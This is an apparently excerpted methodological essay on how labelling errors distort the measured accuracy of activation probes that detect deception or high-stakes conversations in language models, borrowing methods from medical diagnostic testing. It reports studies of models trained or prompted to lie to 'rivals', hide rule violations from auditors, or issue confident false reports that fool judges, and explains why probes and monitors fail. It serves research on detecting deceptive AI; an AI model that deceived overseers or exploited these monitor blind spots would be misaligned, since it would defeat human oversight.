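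Ordinary training pushes every prediction towards its recorded label. Preference optimisation instead samples a set of concept values from the model's current predictions and treats the recorded set as better than the sampled one, though not necessarily correct. If the two sets match, the model doesn't change. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels disturb these updates less than they disturb the updates in ordinary training. But the proof relies on the updates being smaller overall, which also reduces the influence of correct labels, so the case for the method depends mainly on its experimental results. These are good when errors are scattered. But if the recorded label is wrong for every role-played lie, nothing in the data favours a different answer.

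### Soft labels

Earlier work kept the labellers' doubts in the data. For *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to label two birds each by assigning probabilities to the possible values of 28 features, such as wing colour and beak shape. This produced 4,984 "soft" labels. A soft label might give a beak a 70 percent chance of being dagger-shaped and a 30 percent chance of being pointed.

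Collins and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an unsure person corrects a model's concepts. Models trained on yes-or-no labels handled such corrections badly. Training on softened labels helped, but too much softening made the models worse. The researchers used the new probabilities only as test-time corrections. For training on bird photographs, they used CUB's older confidence ratings and had to decide what probability an annotator meant by "probably". Their choice could change the results greatly.

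Annotators tended to underestimate small probabilities and overestimate large ones, and they answered 0 or 100 percent especially often. Collins and colleagues suspect that annotators saved effort by ignoring unlikely values and rounding likely ones up to certainty. The researchers measured these errors against the average CUB labels for each species, which they describe as an approximation of the truth.

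Soft labels are better suited to a labeller who is unsure what an example contains than to labellers who are sure and disagree. In the role-play example, A would give every role-played falsehood a probability of 0 and B would give it 1. Averaging these to 0.5 and weighting the examples accordingly produces (2/3, 2/3), the same vector as splitting the labels evenly. Two unsure labellers who each gave 0.5 would have the same average. An auditor should therefore keep each person's probabilities, because the average alone doesn't distinguish disagreement from uncertainty.

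### When two labels coincide

If the fitting set contains no disputed examples, labellers with different concepts will give it identical labels. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it in a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. The letters that stand for the two answers change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a particular letter.

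On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes. A probe fitted only to these trials could therefore track either one, and no amount of ally data would distinguish the two. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, so the same probe scores give an AUROC for the truth and an AUROC for the prescribed answer that add up to 1.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it answered falsely on every rival trial. A probe fitted to the true bit on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, which means it ranked nearly every pair of rival trials backwards. A probe fitted to ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. Information about the true bit was therefore still there, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that a deceptive model had hidden the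 truth or stopped representing it. The first probe in effect detected the prescribed answer, with an AUROC of 0.994.

Perfect aliasing does not always produce a reversal. Llama-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give rivals a constant answer, but their ally-only probes still followed the truth on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Two other probes were tested on a version of Llama that had been told to deceive rivals. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally trials, so testing them on more examples of the kind they were fitted to would not have distinguished them. On rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

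The result has several limits. The probe fitted to both roles saw about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the improvement may come partly from the extra examples rather than from separating the two labels. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted to both roles could still recover it in the later layers, but none of the models deceived reliably. In the main experiments, every answer was a single letter or digit. The remedy also requires examples of the model lying, which an auditor may not have.

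The labels for the instruction-based probes from Goldowsky-Dill's team are similarly ambiguous because they record only the instruction. Jayabahu notes that "told to lie" and "lied" become the same label if the model always obeys. In a control test, the study gave the model replies that contained no answer, and therefore no lie, but probes still distinguished the two instructions.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the wording of those instructions matters. They fitted 2,000 probes to Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts that followed, the layer and the tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer, 2.5 percent for the facts and 0.6 percent for the tokens. With Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0 percent.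 Researchers who tune the layer but keep the default instructions, which define the label, are therefore adjusting one of the less important choices.

They also wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the default instructions, to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe raised this by 0.032, and choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is partly due to hindsight, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using results from that same dataset. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. This suggests that much of the gain is real.

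The 16 probes represent fewer than 16 separate directions. Six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave highly correlated scores. On artificial datasets built to contain one kind of deception each, the matching probe ranked among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes detect different kinds of deceptive intent. Jayabahu's control suggests that the probes may partly detect different instructions, and the AUROCs do not show which explanation is right.

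One example from Natarajan and colleagues resembles the ally and rival game. A prompt gave Gemma the role of a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, Gemma answered truthfully, and the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe's AUROC on the dataset containing this example was 0.374, worse than guessing. Perfect aliasing could cause such a failure, but Jayabahu does not claim that it did here.

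### Comparing labellers' vectors

An auditor with labels from two people can fit a vector to each set and measure the angle between the two vectors. The angle means little by itself, because two samples labelled by the same person would also give different vectors. There is also no natural scale for judging it. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within 3 degrees of a right angle, so an angle of 37 degrees can look like close agreement.

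The auditor can use each labeller's own variation as the yardstick:

1. Split the transcripts at random into two halves, keeping transcripts from the same scenario together.
2. Fit a vector to each labeller's labels on each half, which gives A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂.
3. Record the cosine between A₁ and A₂ and the one between B₁ and B₂. These show how much each labeller's vector changes with a new sample.
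4. Record the cosines between A₁ and B₂ and between B₁ and A₂. These also include any difference between the labellers.
5. Repeat with a few hundred random splits and average the results.

Comparing A₁ with B₁ would make the labellers look more similar than they are, because both vectors would reflect chance features of the same transcripts. Keeping each scenario's transcripts in one half also matters, because near-copies split across the halves would make each labeller's vector seem more stable than it is.

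If the noise in the two halves is independent, the auditor can estimate the underlying angle from

corrected cosine = cos(A, B) / √[cos(A, A) × cos(B, B)]

Psychologists use the same correction for correlations between unreliable tests. Suppose A's vectors have an average cosine of 0.90 with each other, B's have 0.80, and the average between A's and B's vectors is 0.68. If both labellers had the same concept, the average between them should be about 0.85, the square root of 0.90 × 0.80. The corrected cosine is 0.68/0.85, or 0.80, so correcting for noise reduces the angle between the vectors from about 47 degrees to 37. With as few deceptive transcripts as in the running example, each labeller's own cosines may be close to zero, which would make the correction very unstable. The auditor should then report that the sample is too small to tell whether the labellers' concepts differ.

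Collecting more transcripts gives a second check, because Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/N result implies that sampling variation shrinks as both groups grow, whereas a difference in concepts remains. The result does not fully carry over to TCAV scores, whose variance levelled off in their experiments as N grew, apparently because some images sit so close to the dividing line that a tiny change in the vector flips their sign. They recommend averaging the scores over several runs, so an auditor who compares labellers by TCAV score should do this for each labeller.

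A large corrected angle is good evidence that the labels differ systematically, but not of whose concept is better. A small angle is harder to interpret, because the fitting set may lack the cases the labellers dispute. If it contains no role-play, for example, labellers A and B would produce identical vectors but still disagree about role-played lies in the audit. Before treating a small angle as agreement, the auditor should count the fitting examples the two labelled differently and add cases they are likely to dispute.

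## What wrong labels do to a probe's measured accuracy

How well a probe appears to work also depends on the labels. Suppose a perfect probe flags exactly the 20 deceptive transcripts in the running example. The labeller flagged 67 transcripts, of which only 18 were deceptive, so the audit records the probe's sensitivity as 18 out of 67, or 27 percent. It also counts the two deceptive transcripts that the labeller missed as false alarms. A probe that copied every one of the labeller's labels would score 100 percent, although 49 of its 67 flags would be wrong.

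### Apparent sensitivity and specificity

An audit's labels serve as its reference standard, the medical term for the best available method of deciding whether the target condition is present. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) uses "apparent" for accuracy measured against an imperfect reference standard. If the label errors are random, apparent accuracy can be calculated from the probe's true sensitivity *s*, its true specificity *c*, and the label error rates *a* and *b*. As before, *a* is the share of transcripts labelled "deceptive" that are honest, and *b* is the share of those labelled "honest" that are deceptive.

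Of the transcripts labelled "deceptive", a share 1 − *a* really are, and the probe flags a fraction *s* of them. The rest are honest, and the probe flags a fraction 1 − *c* of those. The same reasoning applies to the transcripts labelled "honest", which gives

apparent sensitivity = (1 − a)s + a(1 − c)

apparent specificity = (1 − b)c + b(1 − s)

In the running example, *a* is 49/67, or 0.73, and *b* is 2/933, or 0.002. The perfect probe's apparent specificity is 99.8 percent, close to the true 100 percent, but its apparent sensitivity is only 27 percent. A probe with a true sensitivity of 0.90 and a true specificity of 0.95 has an apparent sensitivity of 28 percent, slightly higher than the perfect probe's, because a few of its false alarms fall on transcripts that the labeller also flagged by mistake.

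These figures depend on how common deception is. If half of the 1,000 transcripts were deceptive, the perfect probe would appear to have a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 90 percent with the same labeller. Researchers often choose sensitivity and specificity because these measures don't vary with prevalence when the reference is perfect, but Foody shows that they do vary with it when the reference contains errors.

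Wrong labels have led medical researchers to discard a useful test. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) describes an antibody test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, that had a specificity of 73 percent when measured against bacterial culture. A later analysis that did not assume culture was perfect estimated that culture finds only about 62 percent of cases and that the antibody test's specificity is about 95 percent. Many of the test's apparent false positives were probably infected patients whom culture had missed.

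### AUROC under random errors

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the corresponding formula for AUROC:

observed AUROC = (1 − a − b) × true AUROC + (a + b)/2

Suppose 10 percent of each labelled class is wrong, and an auditor tests a perfect detector on pairs of transcripts, one labelled "deceptive" and one labelled "honest". Both labels are right in 81 percent of pairs, and the detector ranks all of those correctly. Both labels are wrong in 1 percent, and the detector's ranking always contradicts them. In the other 18 percent, the two transcripts belong to the same true class, so the detector's ranking matches the labels by chance, half the time. The detector's measured accuracy, the share of pairs where its ranking matches the labels, is therefore 0.81 + 0.09, or 0.90.

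A perfect detector can therefore score no higher than 1 − (a + b)/2. In the running example this maximum is 0.63, and most auditors would abandon a probe with that score.

Menon and colleagues conclude from the same formula that, as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, a detector with a higher true AUROC also has a higher expected observed AUROC. Researchers can therefore choose the best detector without knowing how many labels are wrong. But label errors shrink the differences between detectors' AUROCs. In the running example, true AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.95 become 0.63 and 0.62. With only 67 transcripts labelled "deceptive", the standard error of each observed figure is about 0.04, so the audit is very unlikely to distinguish the two probes.

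The formula assumes that every transcript has one true class and that, within each class, label errors are unrelated to the probe's scores. It fails if labellers tend to miss subtle deception and the probe also gives subtle deception low scores.

### Recall at a low false positive rate

Goldowsky-Dill's team reported the recall of its deception probes at a false positive rate of 1 percent. This measure can fall sharply when only a few of the negative labels are wrong.

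Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, study data in which the positive labels are trustworthy but the "negatives" are merely unlabelled. Their example is a protein. A laboratory experiment can show that it has a certain function, but a failed experiment does not show that it lacks the function. In such data,

observed false positive rate = b × recall + (1 − b) × true false positive rate

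Suppose 3 percent of the transcripts labelled "honest" are really deceptive, and every "deceptive" label is right. A perfect probe gives the mislabelled transcripts high scores, and each one above the threshold counts as a false alarm. To keep the observed false-alarm rate at 1 percent, the auditor has to raise the threshold until the probe flags only a third of the mislabelled transcripts. If the labelling errors are random, the correctly labelled deceptive transcripts have the same spread of scores, so the probe flags only a third of those too. The measured recall is then 33 percent, even though the probe could catch every deceptive transcript without a real false alarm. The observed AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.985.

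The table gives the figures for a perfect probe under several patterns of random error.

| Test set | *a* | *b* | Observed AUROC | Recall at 1% observed false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of "honest" labels wrong | 0 | 0.03 | 0.985 | 33% |
| 10% of each labelled class wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9% |
| Running example's labeller, half of transcripts deceptive | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 10% |
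| Running example, 2% deceptive | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 27% |

Balancing the test set raises the AUROC but lowers recall. If 500 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, a labeller who misses one in ten leaves 50 deceptive transcripts among the 525 labelled "honest". If only 20 are deceptive, just two end up among the 933 labelled "honest", and it is the honest transcripts wrongly labelled "deceptive" that lower recall.

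An auditor who gets a high AUROC but low recall should reread the "honest" transcripts that the probe scores highest, because a handful of them set the threshold (about nine in the running example, or 1 percent of the transcripts labelled "honest"). The auditor should also reread some transcripts on which the probe and the label agree. Otherwise, the check will miss the label errors that raise the probe's measured accuracy and find only those that lower it.

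### Shared mistakes

When label errors are random, auditors can treat a probe's published AUROC as a minimum. Jain and colleagues prove that the true AUROC is then higher than the observed one whenever some labels are wrong and the observed AUROC is above 0.5.

Even random labelling errors can make a probe's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, look higher than it is. In the running example, a probe that flags transcripts at random has a true precision of 2 percent but an apparent precision of 6.7 percent, because the labeller flags 6.7 percent of all transcripts. In Foody's simulations, independent errors made precision look too high at some prevalences and too low at others.

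Errors that the probe shares with the labeller inflate its measured accuracy far more. The next table compares probes in the running example. All but the first have the same true accuracy as the labeller.

| Probe | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| Mistakes unrelated to the labeller's | 90% | 95% | 28% |
| Repeats 12 of the labeller's 49 false alarms | 90% | 95% | 42% |
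| Repeats all of the labeller's mistakes | 90% | 95% | 100% |

The probe whose mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's would repeat two or three of the labeller's false alarms by chance. A probe that repeats about ten more than that has an apparent sensitivity 14 percentage points higher, even though it is no better at finding deception.

Foody gives a similar example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. The classifier has a true sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent, and the reference labels have 90 percent for both. The classifier's apparent sensitivity is 50 percent if its errors are independent of the reference's, and 94 percent if it repeats every reference error. Foody also simulated a classifier that performed no better than chance, scored against a reference with 30 percent of its labels wrong, and again let the errors coincide. The classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient,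 which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, reached 0.65.

Foody's shared errors are an extreme case, but partly shared errors can also inflate measured accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a test that detects 80 percent of typhoid cases, judged against a reference test that detects half of them and raises no false alarms. If the two tests' results are independent among people with typhoid, the apparent sensitivity is the correct 80 percent. If the results have a correlation of 0.4 among those patients, it rises to 96 percent.

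A probe fitted to wrong labels can learn the labeller's mistakes. For example, the labellers who looked for believed-false statements flagged 42 transcripts, of which only 12 were strategically deceptive. A probe for falsehood fitted to such labels could match all 42, while a perfect probe for strategic deception would match only 12 and appear to have a sensitivity of 29 percent. The auditor would choose the wrong probe, and labelling more transcripts in the same way would only make the auditor more confident in that choice. Menon and colleagues' result about ranking detectors does not apply here, because it covers only random errors. Statistical corrections are also unreliable here. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports simulations in which every correction method tested did poorly when the test's errors depended on the reference standard's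 errors.

### "High-stakes" probes and GPT-4o's labels

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used one LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to label the data for both fitting and scoring their probes. The probes are meant to detect conversations whose text suggests that significant harm could follow, such as a request for urgent medical advice. GPT-4o wrote and labelled about 8,000 short texts for fitting. It also labelled six existing datasets for scoring, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and Aya Redteaming, a collection of prompts designed to draw out harmful replies.

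GPT-4o rated each text's stakes from 1 to 10 and its own confidence on the same scale. The researchers discarded texts rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence, then balanced each scoring dataset so that half of its texts were high-stakes. They fitted the probes to Llama-3.3-70B's activations.

The best probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic texts and a mean of about 0.916 on the six outside datasets, including 0.95 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations and 0.90 on Aya. Medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the task performed comparably but used about a million times as much compute. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the probe detected 43 percent of the high-stakes texts, and the best language model detected 55 percent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes are suited to a low-compute first screening, with a more compute-intensive model checking the uncertain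 cases.

To check GPT-4o's labels, the paper's main contributors rated samples of the scoring datasets themselves, two people to each text.

| Dataset | Raters agreed with each other | Raters agreed with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MT Samples (medical reports) | 85% (±12) | 93% (±8) |
| Mental Health | 85% (±12) | 92% (±6) |
| HH-RLHF | 80% (±13) | 89% (±10) |
| ToolACE (tool use) | 79% (±13) | 87% (±8) |
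| MTS Dialog (doctor and patient) | 78% (±14) | 84% (±9) |
| Aya Redteaming | 58% (±21) | 75% (±13) |
| Average | 78% | 87% |

The samples were small. The paper reports 20 texts per dataset, but its percentages and intervals imply nearly twice as many for most datasets and only slightly more than 20 for Aya. The published overall intervals, ±14 and ±9 points, appear to be averages of the six datasets' intervals, which overstates the uncertainty. If the datasets are independent, the intervals for the two overall averages would be about ±6 and ±4 points. The results for Aya are much less certain, and the researchers note that many of its prompts call for cultural knowledge, such as a request for a funny story about sati, the historical practice of widow-burning in India.

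If the raters were always right and GPT-4o's errors were random, GPT-4o would have mislabelled about 13 percent of texts, and even a perfect probe would average an AUROC of no more than 0.87. The actual probe averaged 0.916. On Aya, the limit would be 0.75, but the probe scored 0.90. Either the raters made many of the mistakes, or GPT-4o made mistakes that the probe repeats.

The agreement rates fit more than one explanation. If each rater independently mislabelled about 13 percent of texts, two raters would agree 78 percent of the time, and each would agree with a flawless judge 87 percent of the time. These figures match the average agreement observed between raters and between raters and GPT-4o, so GPT-4o could be labelling almost without error. But it could also agree well with the raters because it shares some of their mistakes, or because its concept of "high-stakes" is halfway between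 theirs. To distinguish these explanations, new raters would have to examine the disputed texts and explain their decisions.

McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probes "may simply learn to replicate" GPT-4o's interpretation, but they give two reasons for trusting the approach. First, GPT-4o agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. This is evidence that its labels are reasonable, but it does not rule out shared mistakes. Second, they say its stakes ratings track some dangerous behaviours. In tests of deception by Llama-3.3-70B, higher ratings went with more deception on two sets of scenarios, showed no clear relation on two others, and went with less on a fifth, where the model could hide a rule violation from an auditor. The researchers call these results very unclear. A conversation can also be high-stakes without any deception, so even a strong correlation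 would have been weak evidence that the labels were correct.

Wrong labels can also lower the scores of the language models used for comparison. DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 scored slightly below Llama-3.3-70B with a carefully chosen prompt. McKenzie and colleagues suggest these two models may interpret "high-stakes" differently. If so, a model that judged stakes better than GPT-4o would lose points wherever it was right and GPT-4o's label was wrong.

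### When the labeller and the probe use the same evidence

The problem is larger in dentistry. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the labels came from people who read the same images as the AI, and in another the source was unclear. Yet a single digital X-ray reveals only about 27 percent of the inflammation that microscopy of the tissue confirms. By the review's calculation, an AI system with a reported sensitivity of 0.90 against such labels would find about 26 percent of real disease if its findings followed the labels.

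One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3 percent when compared with two people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9 percent when compared with specialists reading three-dimensional scans. The first evaluation used only 20 X-rays and the studies differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Alkhattab and Bokhary note that an AI system might also detect disease that the readers missed, so its true sensitivity could be higher than they calculated. A study that takes its labels from the same image the AI reads cannot show whether the measured sensitivity is too high or too low.

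They recommend reference labels based on information the AI system did not have. Hiding the system's output from the human readers is not enough, because the readers and the system would both still miss whatever the image fails to show. They accept labels from the same image when the target is visible in it.

By that standard, GPT-4o's labels for high stakes are easier to defend than its labels for deception would be. McKenzie and colleagues define high stakes by what the text indicates, so a careful reader has most of the relevant evidence. Whether a model's report is deceptive often depends on facts outside the report. A judge who reads only "all tests passed" is likely to believe it, and a probe fitted to that judge's labels may learn to classify confident false reports as honest. Collecting more labels from the same judge would not expose the mistake, but checking the labels against a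 record of the test results would.

### Discarding ambiguous cases

Removing ambiguous texts from a test set raises a probe's measured accuracy if the probe does worse on them. Suppose a probe is right on 95 percent of clear texts and 60 percent of ambiguous ones, and 30 percent of the texts it is used on are ambiguous. Its accuracy would be 95 percent on a test without ambiguous texts, but about 85 percent in use.

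*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) tested detectors of offensive language on texts grouped by how far annotators agreed. Performance fell sharply as agreement declined, with F1 between 0.55 and 0.57 on the most disputed texts. According to the paper, a system can score well because its benchmark lacks difficult examples.

McKenzie and colleagues' probe also made mistakes on difficult examples the researchers wrote by hand. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency".

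Filtering also makes the labels look better. McKenzie and colleagues' raters saw only texts that GPT-4o had rated clearly high or low, so their 87 percent agreement with it doesn't measure agreement on the texts that were filtered out. Even on the remaining texts, the raters disagreed with each other 22 percent of the time, which suggests that GPT-4o's uncertainty poorly predicts people's. A confidence filter also can't remove mistakes that GPT-4o makes with high confidence, and a consistent misreading of the concept is likely to produce such mistakes.

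Leaving out annotators who often dissent can have the same effect as leaving out disputed texts. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested models that predict each annotator's labels instead of one merged label. The models made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with the others. The number of labels each person supplied had no clear effect on the errors, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not reduce them.

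Filtering out ambiguous examples is easier to justify when fitting a probe than when testing it. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, classifiers trained on texts with high or moderate annotator agreement did best even on the most disputed test texts. An auditor can therefore fit a probe to clear cases, but should keep the ambiguous ones in the test set, score them separately and report how common they are.

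## How medicine tests a diagnostic without a perfect reference

Medical researchers have long had to score tests against reference labels that may be wrong. They call the test under study the index test and compare it with a reference standard for the same target condition. In an audit, the probe is the index test. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, adds that a reference standard must not use the index test's result.

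Under the guidance, a company without an accepted reference standard should also call its results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, although the calculations are the same. In the running example, the perfect probe's 27 percent would be its positive percent agreement with the labeller, and readers would be less likely to mistake it for the share of deception the probe catches.

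*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating a diagnostic test when the reference is imperfect or missing. It identifies 51 statistical methods for studies in which a trusted reference exists but some patients never receive it, often because it is expensive or invasive. When no trusted reference exists, researchers can use latent class models, which infer each test's error rates from the pattern of results, or one of the methods below.

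| Method | Procedure | Main assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Adjust the results for the reference's known error rates | The error rates apply to these cases | Small mistakes in the rates cause large ones in the result |
| Composite reference | Combine several imperfect tests by a fixed rule | The tests target the same condition and miss different cases | The rule changes what counts as positive |
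| Discrepant analysis | Recheck cases where the index test and reference disagree | Both are right when they agree | The index test looks too good |
| Expert panel | Have several experts judge all the evidence | The experts' joint judgement is close to the truth | Shared mistakes, dominant members, knowledge of the index test's result |

### Correcting for known error rates

The share of transcripts a labeller flags depends on the true prevalence, π:

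share flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

π = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, the labeller flags 6.7 percent of transcripts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so π is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 0.02. The auditor recovers the correct total of 20 deceptive transcripts without learning which ones they are.

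When deception is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the auditor assumed 0.94 instead of 0.95, the estimate would fall from 20 deceptive transcripts to 8. At 0.96 it would rise to 31, and at 0.93 it would be negative. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 0.80 instead of 0.90 would only raise the estimate to 23. The auditor would need about 1,800 transcripts known to be honest to measure the specificity to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. Those transcripts would also have to resemble the ones in the audit, because a labeller who rarely misjudges trivia answers may often misjudge reports on long software tasks.

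The same formula can correct a probe's sensitivity if the auditor applies it only to the transcripts the probe flagged. The perfect probe flags 20, and the labeller calls 18 of them, or 90 percent, deceptive. The formula corrects that share to (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 1, so all 20 are deceptive and the probe's sensitivity is 100 percent.

This step also assumes that the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's. A probe as accurate as the labeller would repeat two or three of the labeller's 49 false alarms by chance. If it repeats 12, its corrected sensitivity is 146 percent, which is impossible, so the auditor can tell that an assumption is wrong. If it repeats four, its corrected sensitivity is 99 percent, and the auditor can't tell from that figure that anything is wrong.

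*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes in head scans, shows how to apply the correction when the reference's error rates are unknown. The researchers had kept only the radiologists' consensus, so they could not measure how often the radiologists disagreed. They recalculated the software's accuracy for nine combinations of reference sensitivity and specificity. They then drew 50,000 more pairs at random from ranges centred on 92 and 98 percent, discarded any that implied a negative number of patients, and reported the share they kept. A low share means the assumed error rates probably don't fit the data. The method assumes the software's errors are unrelated to the radiologists', so it does not account for mistakes they share.

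### Composite references

Researchers can also build a reference by combining several imperfect tests. The FDA's example for infection with *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, combines a culture, a tissue examination and a test for an enzyme the bacterium produces. Researchers use a fixed rule to combine the results and leave out the test being evaluated.

The choice of rule matters most when the condition is rare. Suppose two labellers with the running example's error rates make independent mistakes. If the auditor counts a transcript as deceptive when either labeller flags it, the composite catches nearly all of the 20 deceptive transcripts but flags about 115, so about five out of six flags are wrong. If the auditor requires both labellers to flag it, the composite flags about 19 transcripts, of which about 16 are deceptive, and misses about four deceptive ones.

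These figures are too optimistic if the labellers tend to make the same mistakes. The labellers must also be looking for the same thing. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) stresses this for statistical models that combine tests, and the requirement applies equally to a fixed rule. If one LLM judge looks for false statements and another for attempts to mislead, an "either" rule creates a target condition broader than both. It would count a sarcastic remark as deception because the first judge flagged it as false.

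### Discrepant analysis

In discrepant analysis, researchers apply the index test and an imperfect reference to everyone, then use a third test on the cases where the two disagree. If the third test contradicts the reference, they change the reference's result and recalculate.

The FDA illustrates the problem with 220 hypothetical patients. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9 percent. A perfect third test settles the nine disagreements and supports the new test in eight. Correcting the older test's results in those eight cases raises agreement to 219 out of 220, or 99.5 percent. But both tests are wrong about seven of the 211 patients they agree on, and nobody rechecks those. In the corrected table, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 infected patients, about 98 percent, but it actually finds 44 of 51, or 86 percent.

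Rechecking only the cases where the new test and the reference disagree can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so the new test's score can't fall. In the running example, a probe that is as accurate as the labeller but makes unrelated mistakes has an apparent sensitivity of 28 percent. Even settling every disagreement by coin flip would raise that to about 64 percent.

Auditors do the same thing when they reread only a probe's apparent errors, correct any wrong labels they find and score the probe again. A probe that matched every label, including the labeller's mistakes, would have no apparent errors to reread, so it would keep its perfect score.

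Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that discrepant analysis isn't always worse than leaving the labels alone. For the probe with unrelated mistakes, a perfect rereading of the about 97 disagreements would raise the apparent sensitivity from 28 to 92 percent, close to the true 90. But the auditor can't tell from the disagreements alone whether the mistakes are unrelated.

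To fix this, they also recheck a random sample of the agreements. In an invented example with 3,000 patients, the index test appears to be 90 percent sensitive when compared with an imperfect reference. They apply a perfect test to 200 patients from each of the four combinations of results, scale the proportions up to all 3,000 patients, and estimate the true sensitivity at 95.6 percent. This takes 800 perfect tests. Comparing the index test directly with the perfect one would take about 1,450 for the same precision.

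This remedy works less well when the condition is rare. In the running example, the probe and the labeller both mark about 885 transcripts as honest. If the auditor rereads 100 of these and finds no deception, as many as 25 deceptive transcripts could plausibly remain among the 885, which is more than the actual number of deceptive transcripts in the whole set. To get a precise figure for sensitivity, the auditor would have to reread most of the 885.

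Discrepant analysis is still in use. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that the panel's positive agreement "improved to 95.3%" after follow-up testing of 62 disagreements, 34 of which remained unresolved. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* follows a sounder procedure. An independent laboratory retested the disagreements without knowing the original results, and the researchers reported its findings separately, leaving the main figures unchanged. An auditor who rereads a probe's apparent errors can likewise publish the results alongside the original scores.

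### Expert panels and incorporation bias

If no test or fixed rule is good enough, researchers can ask experts to weigh all the evidence on each patient. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that did this, 30 of them on psychiatric disorders. Most panels had only two or three members. Some experts decided separately and then combined their verdicts, while others met to discuss each patient. Discussion can correct slips, but *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that "strong personalities" can have too much influence in consensus meetings.

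*Eustachian tube dysfunction* is a study of tests for a disorder of the passage between the ear and throat. The researchers divided six experts into two panels and had both assess 20 of the patients, which let them measure agreement between whole panels, a check that few panels receive.

Panels usually have to answer yes or no when deciding whether a patient has a condition. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, argue that this can bias the index test's measured accuracy because it hides the panel's doubts about individual patients. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* describes an alternative. Three clinicians separately judged whether each patient had a systemic infection, and the researchers averaged their verdicts, counting "yes" as 1, "indeterminate" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.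 A patient with two "yes" verdicts and one "indeterminate" gets a probability of 0.83. The researchers could then treat patients with middling probabilities as more likely to be misclassified.

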